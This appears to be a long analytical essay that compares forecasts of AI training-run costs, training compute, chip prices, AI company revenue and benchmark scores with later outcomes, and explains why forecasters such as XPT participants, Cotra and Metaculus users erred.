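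Estimates for later runs are rougher. Dror Poleg's chart of the record implies an amortised cost of about $400 million by July 2026. Estimates based on rental prices average about twice the amortised ones, which suggests a rental cost of roughly $800 million. The record rises in steps, so its value at the end of 2025 could have been between $192 million and $800 million. If it had grown steadily, it would have been near $550 million. Any of these figures could be too low, because several leading developers no longer publish the information needed to make such estimates.

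### What the XPT participants expected

Superforecasters in the XPT gave a median forecast of $35 million for the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 (Hadshar 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). Their median 5th and 95th percentile forecasts were $10 million and $70 million, a range that reflects a typical participant's uncertainty. The experts' median forecast was $60 million (Hadshar 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*).

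About 30 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered. Only five to seven of the experts specialised in AI, and about a third came from other fields, such as nuclear weapons or climate.

The superforecasters' median forecast for training-run spending at the end of 2030 was $100 million, and their 95th percentile was $250 million, according to a reader's correction beneath Hadshar (2023), *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, 2023) puts the superforecasters' and experts' 2030 forecasts at around $100 million to $180 million, which implies that the experts' forecast was about $180 million. The growth rate that Hadshar derived implies a superforecaster median of about $300 million for 2050, with a 90% range of roughly $50 million to $1 billion.

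Gemini Ultra's $192 million training cost is 5.5 times the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 and 3.2 times the experts'. The typical superforecaster saw only a 5% chance that the figure would exceed $70 million. Costs growing about 2.4-fold a year take nearly two years to rise 5.5-fold, so the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 would have been about right for early 2023.

The forecasters look more accurate on amortised cost, since GPT-4's $40 million is only slightly above the forecast of $35 million. But GPT-4 finished training in 2022. If the cost grew steadily from then to $400 million in July 2026, it would have been about $160 million at the end of 2024, still about 4.6 times the forecast.

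Hadshar also compared the forecast with Epoch AI's 2023 estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train in August 2022. If that estimate is right, the forecast of $35 million was already too low when the tournament closed in October 2022. The participants could not have looked this up, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 or disclosed its training cost.

The longer-range forecasts have also already proved too low, because the question counts the highest spending up to each date. Gemini Ultra's cost at rental prices exceeded both groups' medians for 2030 before the end of 2023. The $400 million estimate for July 2026 is above the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 and their implied median for 2050, even though it is amortised and therefore on the low side.

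In July 2023, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute called the 2024 forecast "already inaccurate". The institute's summary of its 2025 accuracy report gives results for three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad but no value for spending, so the factor of 5.5 is a comparison with Stanford HAI's estimate, not an official score.

Discussion seems to have made the experts less accurate. In a comment on Cotra and Piper's article, Lukas Finnveden noted that the experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and were then revised down, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. He thought the experts' forecasts looked too low even before they lowered them. Another reader suspected groupthink among the superforecasters.

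### The arguments for low and high spending

The tournament organisers had each team summarise its reasoning in writing, and Hadshar quotes these summaries at length. Participants with low forecasts mostly multiplied the cost of recent experiments by a modest factor. Those with high forecasts considered how much a technology company or a country could afford to spend and assumed that developers would move quickly towards that amount.

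The main argument for a low forecast was that training costs had stopped rising. One team wrote that costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years, and put AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system from 2017, in the same range as PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Another team compared GPT-3's $4.6 million with a trend OpenAI had described in 2018, in which the largest runs doubled in size in under four months. Staying on that trend would have required a run of $200 million to $1.5 billion in 2021.

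The second team was right that the 2018 trend had broken, but that did not mean growth had ended. Hadshar cites a later analysis with more data that found a doubling time of about six months. The evidence for the supposed plateau also came from published models, although the question included secret ones. GPT-4 had already cost four to eight times the $10 million plateau, depending on the costing method.

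Participants also doubted that companies could or would keep paying. One team argued that the 2018 trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets. This was a good reason to reject that trend, but not a slower one. Another team thought that money might no longer be easy to raise, and pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Those two companies later paid for Llama 3.1-405B and Gemini Ultra, the two most expensive training runs before 2025 by Stanford HAI's estimates. A company can cut staff and other projects while spending more on AI, so general cost-cutting was weak evidence about how much the largest run would cost.

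The argument from data limits had better technical support. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text. One XPT team concluded that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would not have enough data for the best results, and that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". Less than two years later, Meta released a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

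That team underestimated how much text developers could gather. It also drew too strong a conclusion about cost, which depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A developer who follows the DeepMind result may train a smaller model than planned on more text, so the run may not be cheaper.

Several teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the cost of larger models. One team thought spending would level off after 2030, or even fall. Chips and algorithms did improve, but developers used the savings to train larger models. The argument holds only if developers aim for a fixed level of performance and stop when they reach it.

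One team suggested that spending might hit a ceiling because nobody thought it wise to run an experiment for more than a few months. But developers can spend more in the same time by using more chips at once. The hardware for GPT-4, for example, cost about $800 million to buy. The team also wondered whether researchers were spending so much only to impress others, and whether companies would soon cut back. There has been no sign of that since. The team's other suggestion was that future systems will consist of many separately trained parts, so that no single run is very expensive. It is too early to judge whether this is right.

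Participants thought competition between rich companies and revenue from useful AI systems could push spending up. Some also imagined an international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or an economic boom driven by AI. Spending exceeded the forecasts without such a project or boom. Competition and expected revenue are consistent with what happened, though we can't tell from the cost record how much each contributed.

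Some of the error may have been avoidable. One reader of Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* pointed out that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in the form of computing. That is twice the superforecasters' 95th percentile for a single run in 2030. Another reader replied that the forecasts came before ChatGPT and before any serious information about GPT-4, and were "still low, but not ridiculous". The investment was public evidence that one company could afford far more than $35 million, though it had to cover all of OpenAI's work and so did not prove that a $500 million run was coming. Participants who started from past costs gave this evidence little weight.

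### Cotra's billion-dollar run

Cotra assumed in her 2020 report that the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, in 2020 dollars, and gave $300 million as a conservative figure. The $1 billion figure required spending to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. She argued that several companies were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that only needed to produce promising research, but that a much more expensive run would need to show more commercial value.

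Over the shorter term, she thought it quite likely that a run costing at least $20 million would be complete by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, less than a quarter of the 2020 figure. Hadshar notes that this could be compatible with the forecast if, as Cotra guessed, the largest unreleased models cost two to eight times as much as public ones. The nearest known match for the 2021 figure is GPT-4, which cost $79 million at rental prices. If OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, Cotra's forecast was about eight months early.

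Costs had to grow about 1.9-fold a year to get from $80 million at the end of 2021 to $1 billion at the end of 2025. Cottier and colleagues measured faster growth, 2.4-fold a year, up to 2023, so her forecast was less extreme than it may sound.

Her accuracy depends on what "by 2025" means. If it means the start of the year, the comparison is with Gemini Ultra's $192 million, and her forecast was too high by a factor of 5.2. The superforecasters' forecast was too low by nearly the same factor. If it means the end of 2025, spending would be about $550 million assuming steady growth, and her forecast was too high by a factor of 1.8, or roughly a year early. Her conservative figure was more accurate than her main one on the first reading and equally accurate on the second.

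Hadshar wrote in 2023 that Cotra and the XPT forecasters would probably both be wrong, but that the XPT forecasters would be "much more wrong". Her own best guess was $650 million, halfway between Cotra's two figures. The outcome supports her ranking if Cotra's forecast is taken to run to the end of 2025. Otherwise, the two forecasts were about equally wrong. The error factors don't account for the XPT forecasters' advantage of forecasting two years after Cotra and for an earlier date.

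Cotra twice changed her view of whether a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, after a market downturn had hit technology companies hard, she wrote that this seemed "a little less likely". In August 2023, after GPT-4's release, she and Piper wrote that it would probably happen. As of mid-2026, no public estimate of a run's cost reaches $1 billion, although an undisclosed run could have cost that much. Her 2022 view therefore looks more accurate than her 2023 one, although spending kept growing despite the downturn she gave as her reason.

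### Growth after 2025

Cotra based the forecast for spending after 2025 on what companies could afford. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. The market value of such companies tended to be about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought a company might also be able to borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, for a project as promising as a transformative AI model, meaning one that would profoundly change the world economy.

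From this she guessed that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project by about 2040. She estimated that the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run itself. Growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 means doubling roughly every two years.

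She expected growth to slow after that. In her model, spending doubled every 2.5 years from 2025 until it reached a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy's annual output, then grew only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. For comparison, she put the Manhattan Project at about 1.7% of a year's US output, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme at about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years.

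This reasoning depends on a company believing that the run could produce a transformative model. Hadshar thought that estimates based on such a clear incentive, or on the comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, were upper bounds rather than middle estimates. A private company could spend 1% of national output only if wealth became very concentrated, and a government might never step in. She lengthened the doubling time to three years.

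The corresponding XPT doubling time is 8.4 years, which Hadshar calculated from the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050; no participant forecast it directly. The forecast growth slows sharply after 2030. Spending rises from $35 million in 2024 to $100 million in 2030, a doubling time of about four years, and then to $300 million in 2050, a doubling time of nearly thirteen. One critic applied the long-run rate to the early years and thought that even the most aggressive forecasts reached only $140 million in 2032. He withdrew the number after learning that the 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million.

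The gap between 2.5 and 8.4 years greatly affects longer-term forecasts. Cotra's report estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing to train transformative AI. With her inputs, the model gave a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050. When Hadshar used the superforecasters' medians for spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, that chance fell to about 20% and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Of these inputs, the doubling time of spending made the most difference. The superforecasters would probably have rejected the model, since it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs, and they gave only 3.75%.

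Both doubling times imply a steep slowdown from the growth measured up to 2023, when costs were doubling in under ten months. Soon after the tournament, Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, compared with the superforecasters' range of 6% to 11% and the experts' range of 6% to 20%.

Less than two years of data since the start of 2025 is too little to establish a growth rate meant to hold for decades, but the level in 2030 is easier to bound. From $400 million in July 2026, twofold annual growth would lead to about $9 billion at the end of 2030, and 3.5-fold growth to about $100 billion. Even at the slower rate, the superforecasters' $100 million would be too low by a factor of about 90. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, though investment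 is not directly comparable with the cost of one run.

### The Metaculus question

Metaculus opened question 17418 on 19 June 2023, eight months after the XPT closed and three months after GPT-4 came out. The question covers the most expensive training run in each of several years, and only 25 people have forecast on it.

One year's question has resolved, at $178 million. That was 1.4 times the community's median forecast of $128 million and between its quartiles of $60 million and $214 million. The community gave a 0.2% chance of a figure above $1 billion. The $178 million could be for either 2023 or 2024, since it lies between Stanford HAI's estimates for Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, and Llama 3.1-405B, a 2024 model. The source used to resolve the question is also unclear.

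Metaculus gives the community forecast a peer score of 65.4, where the average participant gets 0. The community forecast was much better than the typical individual's, which suggests that some of the 25 people did badly. Its baseline score, which compares it with spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, was a modest 18.0.

This is a much better result than the XPT's, but the task was easier because forecasters knew that GPT-4 existed and Sam Altman had indicated that it cost more than $100 million. If the median dates from shortly before the question closed, it may reflect published estimates more than foresight.

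For the three years still open, the median forecasts are $379 million, $873 million and more than $1 billion. If the years are consecutive, the community expects costs to slightly more than double each year, which is close to the recent pace. The question's scale stops at $1 billion, so forecasts of $1.2 billion and $20 billion for the last year look the same.

### Predictions by laboratory heads

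Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made some of the highest public predictions. In an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, he said that current models cost about $100 million to train and that models already in training were closer to $1 billion. He expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. His figure for models in training was more a report than a forecast, since he knew his own company's plans.

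Amodei was talking about the cost of training a model, but did not say whether this included experiments or buying chips. In a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman that November, he said companies were operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion, which he expected to pass $10 billion in 2026. He also spoke of ambitions to build $100 billion clusters by 2027, but a cluster is a set of connected chips that a company can use for many training runs over several years.

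Whether he was right depends on how the cost is measured. His $5 billion to $10 billion is 6 to 12 times too high compared with about $800 million in rental prices by July 2026, but it may be close as a purchase price for the hardware. GPT-4's amortised cost was 5% of what its cluster cost to buy, and at the same ratio a $400 million run would need an $8 billion cluster. This is only a rough check, because the ratio varies with the age of the chips and the length of the run.

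Amodei gave a firmer figure in January 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he described as mid-sized, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. His earlier claim was about the largest models, so this figure doesn't contradict it, but it shows that a company's widely used model can cost far less to train than the figures its chief executive gives for frontier models.

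### Forecasts and outcomes compared

All outcomes are at rental prices except the Metaculus resolution, whose basis is uncertain. Those for 2025 and 2026 are rough.

| Forecast | Date made | Target date | Forecast value | Outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, main figure | 2020 | Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $192 million | 5.2 too high |
| Cotra, main figure | 2020 | End of 2025 | $1 billion | About $550 million | 1.8 too high |
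| Cotra, conservative figure | 2020 | Start of 2025 | $300 million | $192 million | 1.6 too high |
| Cotra, conservative figure | 2020 | End of 2025 | $300 million | About $550 million | 1.8 too low |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | End of 2024 | $35 million | $192 million | 5.5 too low |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | End of 2024 | $60 million | $192 million | 3.2 too low |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | End of 2030 | $100 million | About $800 million by July 2026 | 8 too low so far |
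| XPT experts | October 2022 | End of 2030 | About $180 million | About $800 million by July 2026 | 4.4 too low so far |
| Metaculus community | June 2023 or later | 2023 or 2024 | $128 million | $178 million | 1.4 too low |
| Amodei, if he meant a single run | April 2024 | 2025–2026 | $5–10 billion | About $800 million by July 2026 | 6–12 too high so far |

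## Forecasts of computing power, chip prices and company revenue

The rental-price formula for the cost of a training run can be rearranged to give the run's computation, which equals the money spent multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. At $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, an Nvidia H800 chip performs about 6.2 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per dollar, so $100 million buys a run of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth rates also multiply, so if spending triples in a year and chips deliver 50% more operations per dollar, the largest run grows 4.5-fold. Forecasts of any two of these three quantities therefore imply the third, and a bad forecast of training compute must come from misjudging spending, operations per dollar or both.

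Revenue affects spending less directly. Developers pay for training partly from sales and partly with money from investors, who supply it because they expect revenue later. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company's annualised revenue had reached only about $5.5 billion by the end of that year, so sales could not have covered both the research computing and its other costs. In its report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI calculates that if the laboratories' revenue keeps tripling each year, it will pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which is about the scale of investment it projects for the largest models.

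### The 2018 trend and its revision

AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the main finding of OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute", that the computation in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.5 months (3.4 in other versions). Doubling every 18 months, the usual figure for Moore's law, would have produced only 12-fold growth over the same period. AI Impacts had not verified OpenAI's calculations, and forecasters were still arguing about the analysis four years after it was published.

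A quantity with this 3.5-month doubling time grows about 11-fold in a year and 1,250-fold in three years. With the six-month doubling time that later analyses found, it grows fourfold in a year and 64-fold in three.

Two well-known training runs provide a rough check on the revised trend. Cotra estimated that DeepMind's AlphaStar, from 2019, took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a figure cited in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's public forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*. That is an increase of about 3,800-fold, or 12 doublings in roughly six years, which agrees with the revised trend. Had the 2018 trend continued, the largest run of 2025 would have used about 400 times as much computing power as Grok 4.

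Operations per dollar were improving by perhaps 35% to 50% a year, so the 2018 trend required spending to rise seven- or eightfold every year. Some XPT participants rejected the trend as unaffordable, and Eli Lifland had made a similar point when he entered Steinhardt's contest in 2021. He was less confident than the crowd that training compute would keep doubling about every 3.5 months, mainly because he thought companies could not keep raising their cash investment at that pace for long. He was right that the trend would not last, though spending still grew faster than most XPT participants expected.

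### Metaculus forecasts of the largest run

Metaculus has run two long-lived questions on the size of the largest training run. The older one, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), covers several dates and stopped taking forecasts in March 2025. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Metaculus resolved the question for two of those dates at 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

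This question is easy to score wrongly because Metaculus has displayed two different results for the same forecast. For one date, the community's median was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, with quartiles of 7,700 and 37,300. One version of the forecast appears next to a result of 321,000, which would make the median too low by a factor of 19. Another shows 13,500, which is well inside the quartiles and would make the median too high by a factor of only 1.3. The community did better than a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range, and that performance fits the second result much better than the first.

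In January 2025, Metaculus showed a community median of 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the next unresolved date, which is about how much compute Grok 4's training turned out to use. But the forecasters were very unsure. Their upper quartile was 45 times the lower one, and half of the probability lay outside even that range.

The second question, Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022), opened in October 2022. It was part of a tournament on 30 indicators from Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics on human progress. Participants forecast each indicator 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. Metaculus recruited nearly 20 professional forecasters from the most accurate 2% of its users and gave them 20 of the questions, including the one on compute. At least ten of them answered each question. Metaculus also opened all 30 questions to the public,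 and an average of 19 forecasters answered each.

The professionals thought someone would probably soon release a model larger than Minerva, Google's 2022 mathematics model. They expected the computing power used in the largest training run to keep doubling about every ten months for at least the next few years. Some thought it could jump suddenly if AI systems began to improve themselves. In the long run, the professionals expected growth to slow to the rate at which chips become cheaper, possibly starting between 2025 and 2040.

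A ten-month doubling time means 2.3-fold growth a year and 12-fold growth over three years, compared with 64-fold over three years at the six-month doubling time other researchers had already measured. The professionals' growth rate alone would therefore make a forecast for 2025 about five times too low.

An AI-written analysis puts the tournament's medians for 2025 at 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the professionals and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for the public, but these figures are unconfirmed. The professionals' figure is consistent with their reasoning. Compute that doubled every ten months for three years would reach it from 2.4 × 10²⁴, and that starting point is close to the lower of the two values at which Metaculus resolved its older question. If both figures are right, the medians were too low by factors of about 17 and 8 compared with Grok 4. With compute doubling every six months, the professionals were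 about two years behind and the public about a year and a half.

Grok 4 is also only the provisional answer. The tournament's questions normally resolve using the first credible figure from Our World in Data, and later revisions don't count. *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, from Our World in Data, takes its numbers from Epoch AI. Our World in Data last updated it in March 2025, before Grok 4 came out, and the next update is due in December 2026.

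One of the professionals, forecasting the speed of the fastest supercomputer, estimated that chip performance per dollar had improved 1.35-fold a year from 2006 to 2021, then worked out how fast budgets would have to grow to make up the rest. By the same method, 2.3-fold annual growth in AI training compute implies 1.7-fold growth in spending. Cottier and colleagues measured 2.4-fold growth in spending up to 2023, and Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold. For performance per dollar, Epoch AI's figure since 2023 is 1.49-fold a year, much closer to the professional's 1.35. On these numbers, most of the professionals' error was in spending growth, as in the XPT.

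### Thresholds and national leads

Other questions are only about whether a training run will pass a given size. Metaculus (2024) opened one in February 2024 with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The community gave a 90% chance that a run would pass it, but Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, so the forecast received no score. Grok 4's training run later turned out to be about five times the threshold.

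A RAND Forecasting Initiative question covers whether a US or non-US developer will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the next round number, before 1 June 2027. The training compute figures come mainly from Epoch AI's database, but estimates from other research organisations can also count. One more doubling from Grok 4 would be enough, and with a six-month doubling time that was due around the beginning of 2026. But the model must be published before the deadline, and someone must be able to estimate its training compute, so forecasters have to predict disclosure as well as computing power.

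Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. The projection combines past trends in investment and other inputs with the tendency of models to cluster near the frontier, and it covers three scenarios for future development. It implies that the count will more than double every year, which matters to governments that use compute thresholds like this one to decide which models to regulate.

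Steinhardt's contest had a question about the relative size of the largest American and Chinese experiments. In 2021 the American one was about six times as large. The crowd expected China to be ahead by 2025, while Lifland expected the United States to keep a smaller lead. Lifland was right that the United States would stay ahead, since the largest known run of 2025 was American. On a similar Metaculus question, the median forecast of 24 people was a gap of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP between the largest models of non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries at the start of 2030. Grok 4 alone took 19 times that much compute to train, so the gap can be that small only if the authoritarian countries almost catch up.

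### Chip prices

Question 47 of the XPT was about the lowest price of one GFLOPS with a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, in 2021 dollars. One GFLOPS is a speed of a billion operations a second, so converting the price into operations per dollar requires an assumption about how long the processor will run. For example, a chip that costs 3 cents per GFLOPS and runs at full speed for two years performs about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, or half as many if it runs for one year.

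Hadshar did a conversion of this kind and got a median superforecaster forecast of 7.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar for 2024, with a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. She compared this with an Epoch AI estimate and judged that the forecast was already inaccurate in 2023.

Rental prices for Nvidia's H800 give a less clear result. At the chip's peak speed, Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour buys 1.2 × 10¹⁸ to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. At any price below about $2.40, that is above the XPT's 90% range. At 35% utilisation, the same prices buy 4.2 × 10¹⁷ to 8.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, a range that includes the superforecasters' median. Peak speed is the better match for a question about the price of a GFLOPS, so the forecast looks too low, but by a factor of two or three, which is much less than the same group's error on spending.

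The price of computing power also depends on the buyer. In her 2020 report, Cotra forecast about 4.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar for 2025. Two years later she raised this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, almost ten times as much. She explained that she had used the rental price of Nvidia's V100 chip, about $1 an hour, while large companies paid a third to half as much. The V100 was also out of date by then. At Denain and Wu's prices, her revised figure is above even the H800's peak. But a developer that owns its chips pays roughly half the rental price, and at peak speed could get up to 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Cotra's two forecasts cover nearly the whole range of what a buyer might have got, which depended on the contract and on how well the buyer used the chips.

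The price of computation seems to have fallen faster so far than forecast. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that it will halve every 4.1 years, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years. In Cotra's model, it halves every 2.5 years. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which implies a halving time of 1.7 years. The forecasts cover decades, so a few fast years don't refute them, particularly if some of the gains can happen only once.

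Cotra expected such one-time gains, including a sixfold improvement within five to ten years from designing chips specifically for deep learning. About a factor of three would come from reducing the cost of moving data, which accounted for 70% to 80% of a chip's cost, and a factor of two from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Prices had fallen more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than before, but she was reluctant to extrapolate from that decade over a much longer period because the older, faster trend had continued through more than one change in the type of hardware. She called her price forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", since she had neither read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts.

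### Training efficiency on ImageNet

Developers can also get more from each operation by using better algorithms. In Question 48 of the XPT, participants forecast how much more efficiently developers would be able to train an image classifier by the end of 2024 and 2030 than with AlexNet, the 2012 system that made deep learning famous. The question used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the benchmark. A method that matches AlexNet's accuracy with one-hundredth of the computation is 100 times as efficient.

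Hadshar used the forecasts as the algorithmic efficiency input to Cotra's model because no other XPT question came closer, but the connection is weak. Cotra had started from measurements on narrow tasks, then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She argued that many researchers can work directly on reducing the computing power needed for a fixed image test, but nobody can do this for a model that does not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement, and a better image classifier may contribute to only one of them.

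A technique that reduces the computation needed to train an image classifier may not help a language model. AlexNet's accuracy is also very low by current standards, and methods that save computation on a small model do not necessarily save as much on a large one. If researchers lose interest in reaching that accuracy with less computation, measured progress on ImageNet will stop even if language models continue to improve.

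The size of any adjustment for all this is largely guesswork. Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model and said there was "massive room for judgment". When Hadshar applied a rough version of Cotra's adjustment to the XPT forecasts, the model's results did not change much. So using an ImageNet question probably did not distort that comparison much, but the answers are still poor evidence about the efficiency of language models.

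### Company revenue in 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, typically the latest month's multiplied by 12. The median forecast, made only about a year ahead, was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as high. Respondents came much closer on most of the survey's benchmarks.

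The respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Epoch AI reports that only 57.7% of the 111 valid 80% intervals for revenue contained the outcome. On the survey's other six numerical questions, the share was between 70% and 87%.

Respondents may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year. The companies' annualised revenue was $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $30.4 billion a year later. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, they took in about $15 billion during 2025, close to the $16 billion forecast.

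However, respondents' written explanations do not support this theory. Of the 33 explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, while 22 were too vague to tell. Lifland also pointed out that the survey displayed the current figure in annualised form. Anyone who multiplied that figure by an expected growth rate would have reached the same answer whether or not they understood the term.

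The displayed figure was itself out of date. It was $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, when the companies had reached about $6.4 billion by December ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic). How much this mattered depends on how respondents used it:

| Assumption | Growth factor | Starting value | Forecast | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast as given | 3.4 | $4.7 billion | $16.0 billion | 1.9 too low |
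| Same growth factor from the corrected value | 3.4 | $6.4 billion | $21.8 billion | 1.4 too low |
| Threefold growth from the corrected value | 3.0 | $6.4 billion | $19.2 billion | 1.6 too low |
| Same annual growth, if respondents allowed 16 months from August | 2.5 | $6.4 billion | $16.0 billion | 1.9 too low |

The old figure explains about half of the error, measured in doublings, if respondents treated $4.7 billion as the value at the end of 2024, but none of it if they noticed the August date and allowed for the extra four months. The second reading fits the written explanations better, since it implies growth of 2.5-fold a year and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple annually. Epoch AI's calculation assumes threefold growth, the top of that range, and still falls $11 billion short.

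The remaining explanation is that few respondents expected revenue to grow as much as it did, about 4.8-fold in a year. Epoch AI notes that the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else. It suggests that they did worse on revenue than on benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

This matters for forecasts of training costs because developers had more money coming in than even an optimistic forecaster would have assumed. Their combined revenue of $30.4 billion a year is about 38 times the rental cost of the most expensive known run by July 2026, which was roughly $800 million.

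These revenue figures are unaudited. The three companies were private in 2025, so outsiders relied on company statements and press reports. Annualised revenue can also overstate what a company will earn if its latest month was unusually good. The $6.4 billion starting value leaves out xAI, so the true growth rate was probably slightly below 4.8-fold. These problems are unlikely to explain an outcome nearly twice the forecast.

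The same organisers ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* again includes revenue among its subjects. If revenue grew from $30.4 billion at the two- to threefold rate that many respondents expected last time, it would reach $61 billion to $91 billion at the end of 2026. Growth at the 2025 rate would bring it to about $144 billion.

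## Forecasts of benchmark scores

One model can have several scores on the same benchmark, and the difference between them can be larger than a year of progress. This makes benchmark questions harder to settle than they look, even though developers publish their scores and, unlike with questions about spending, nobody has to estimate chip prices.

### One model, several scores

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that presents the test problems to a model, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. The second harness used OpenAI's own features for managing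 that earlier work. The foundation uses the 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, while OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9%. A forecaster who had predicted 65% would have been wrong by about 2 points or about 35, depending on which harness the question's resolution criteria allowed.

Access to tools has a similar effect. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems used in Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest, the best accepted score at the end of June 2023 was 69.6%. A paper that August reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could write and run programs. One of the benchmark's creators objected to counting such results because a short program can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand possible answers, and the people who provided the human comparison scores had no calculators. But a reader of a Metaculus question on MATH found no restriction on tools in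 its text.

Faulty problems can put the highest achievable score on a benchmark well below 100%, and forecasters seldom know where that ceiling is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of its problems. Scores from 2025 come from the uncorrected version and may understate what the models could do. The ceiling can be calculated for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. From the limits of the seven tasks, Epoch AI calculates that the highest possible average is about 1.82. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast higher scores than this, although they could have worked out the ceiling themselves.

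Maintainers also change their tests. The OSWorld team replaced or altered most of its computer-use tasks in July 2025 and has since revised the instructions for 10% of them. About 10% of the tasks also depend on live web data, which can change. The best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported the same score for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. A reader who missed the version change could mistake this for nine months without progress.

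Even two scores on the same version of a test may cover different problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine that involved a fallback model. Those nine tasks are worth 7.4 points on the full test, more than Astra's claimed lead.

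### Steinhardt's contest

The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind made their first predictions by the end of September 2021, nine months before the first deadline.

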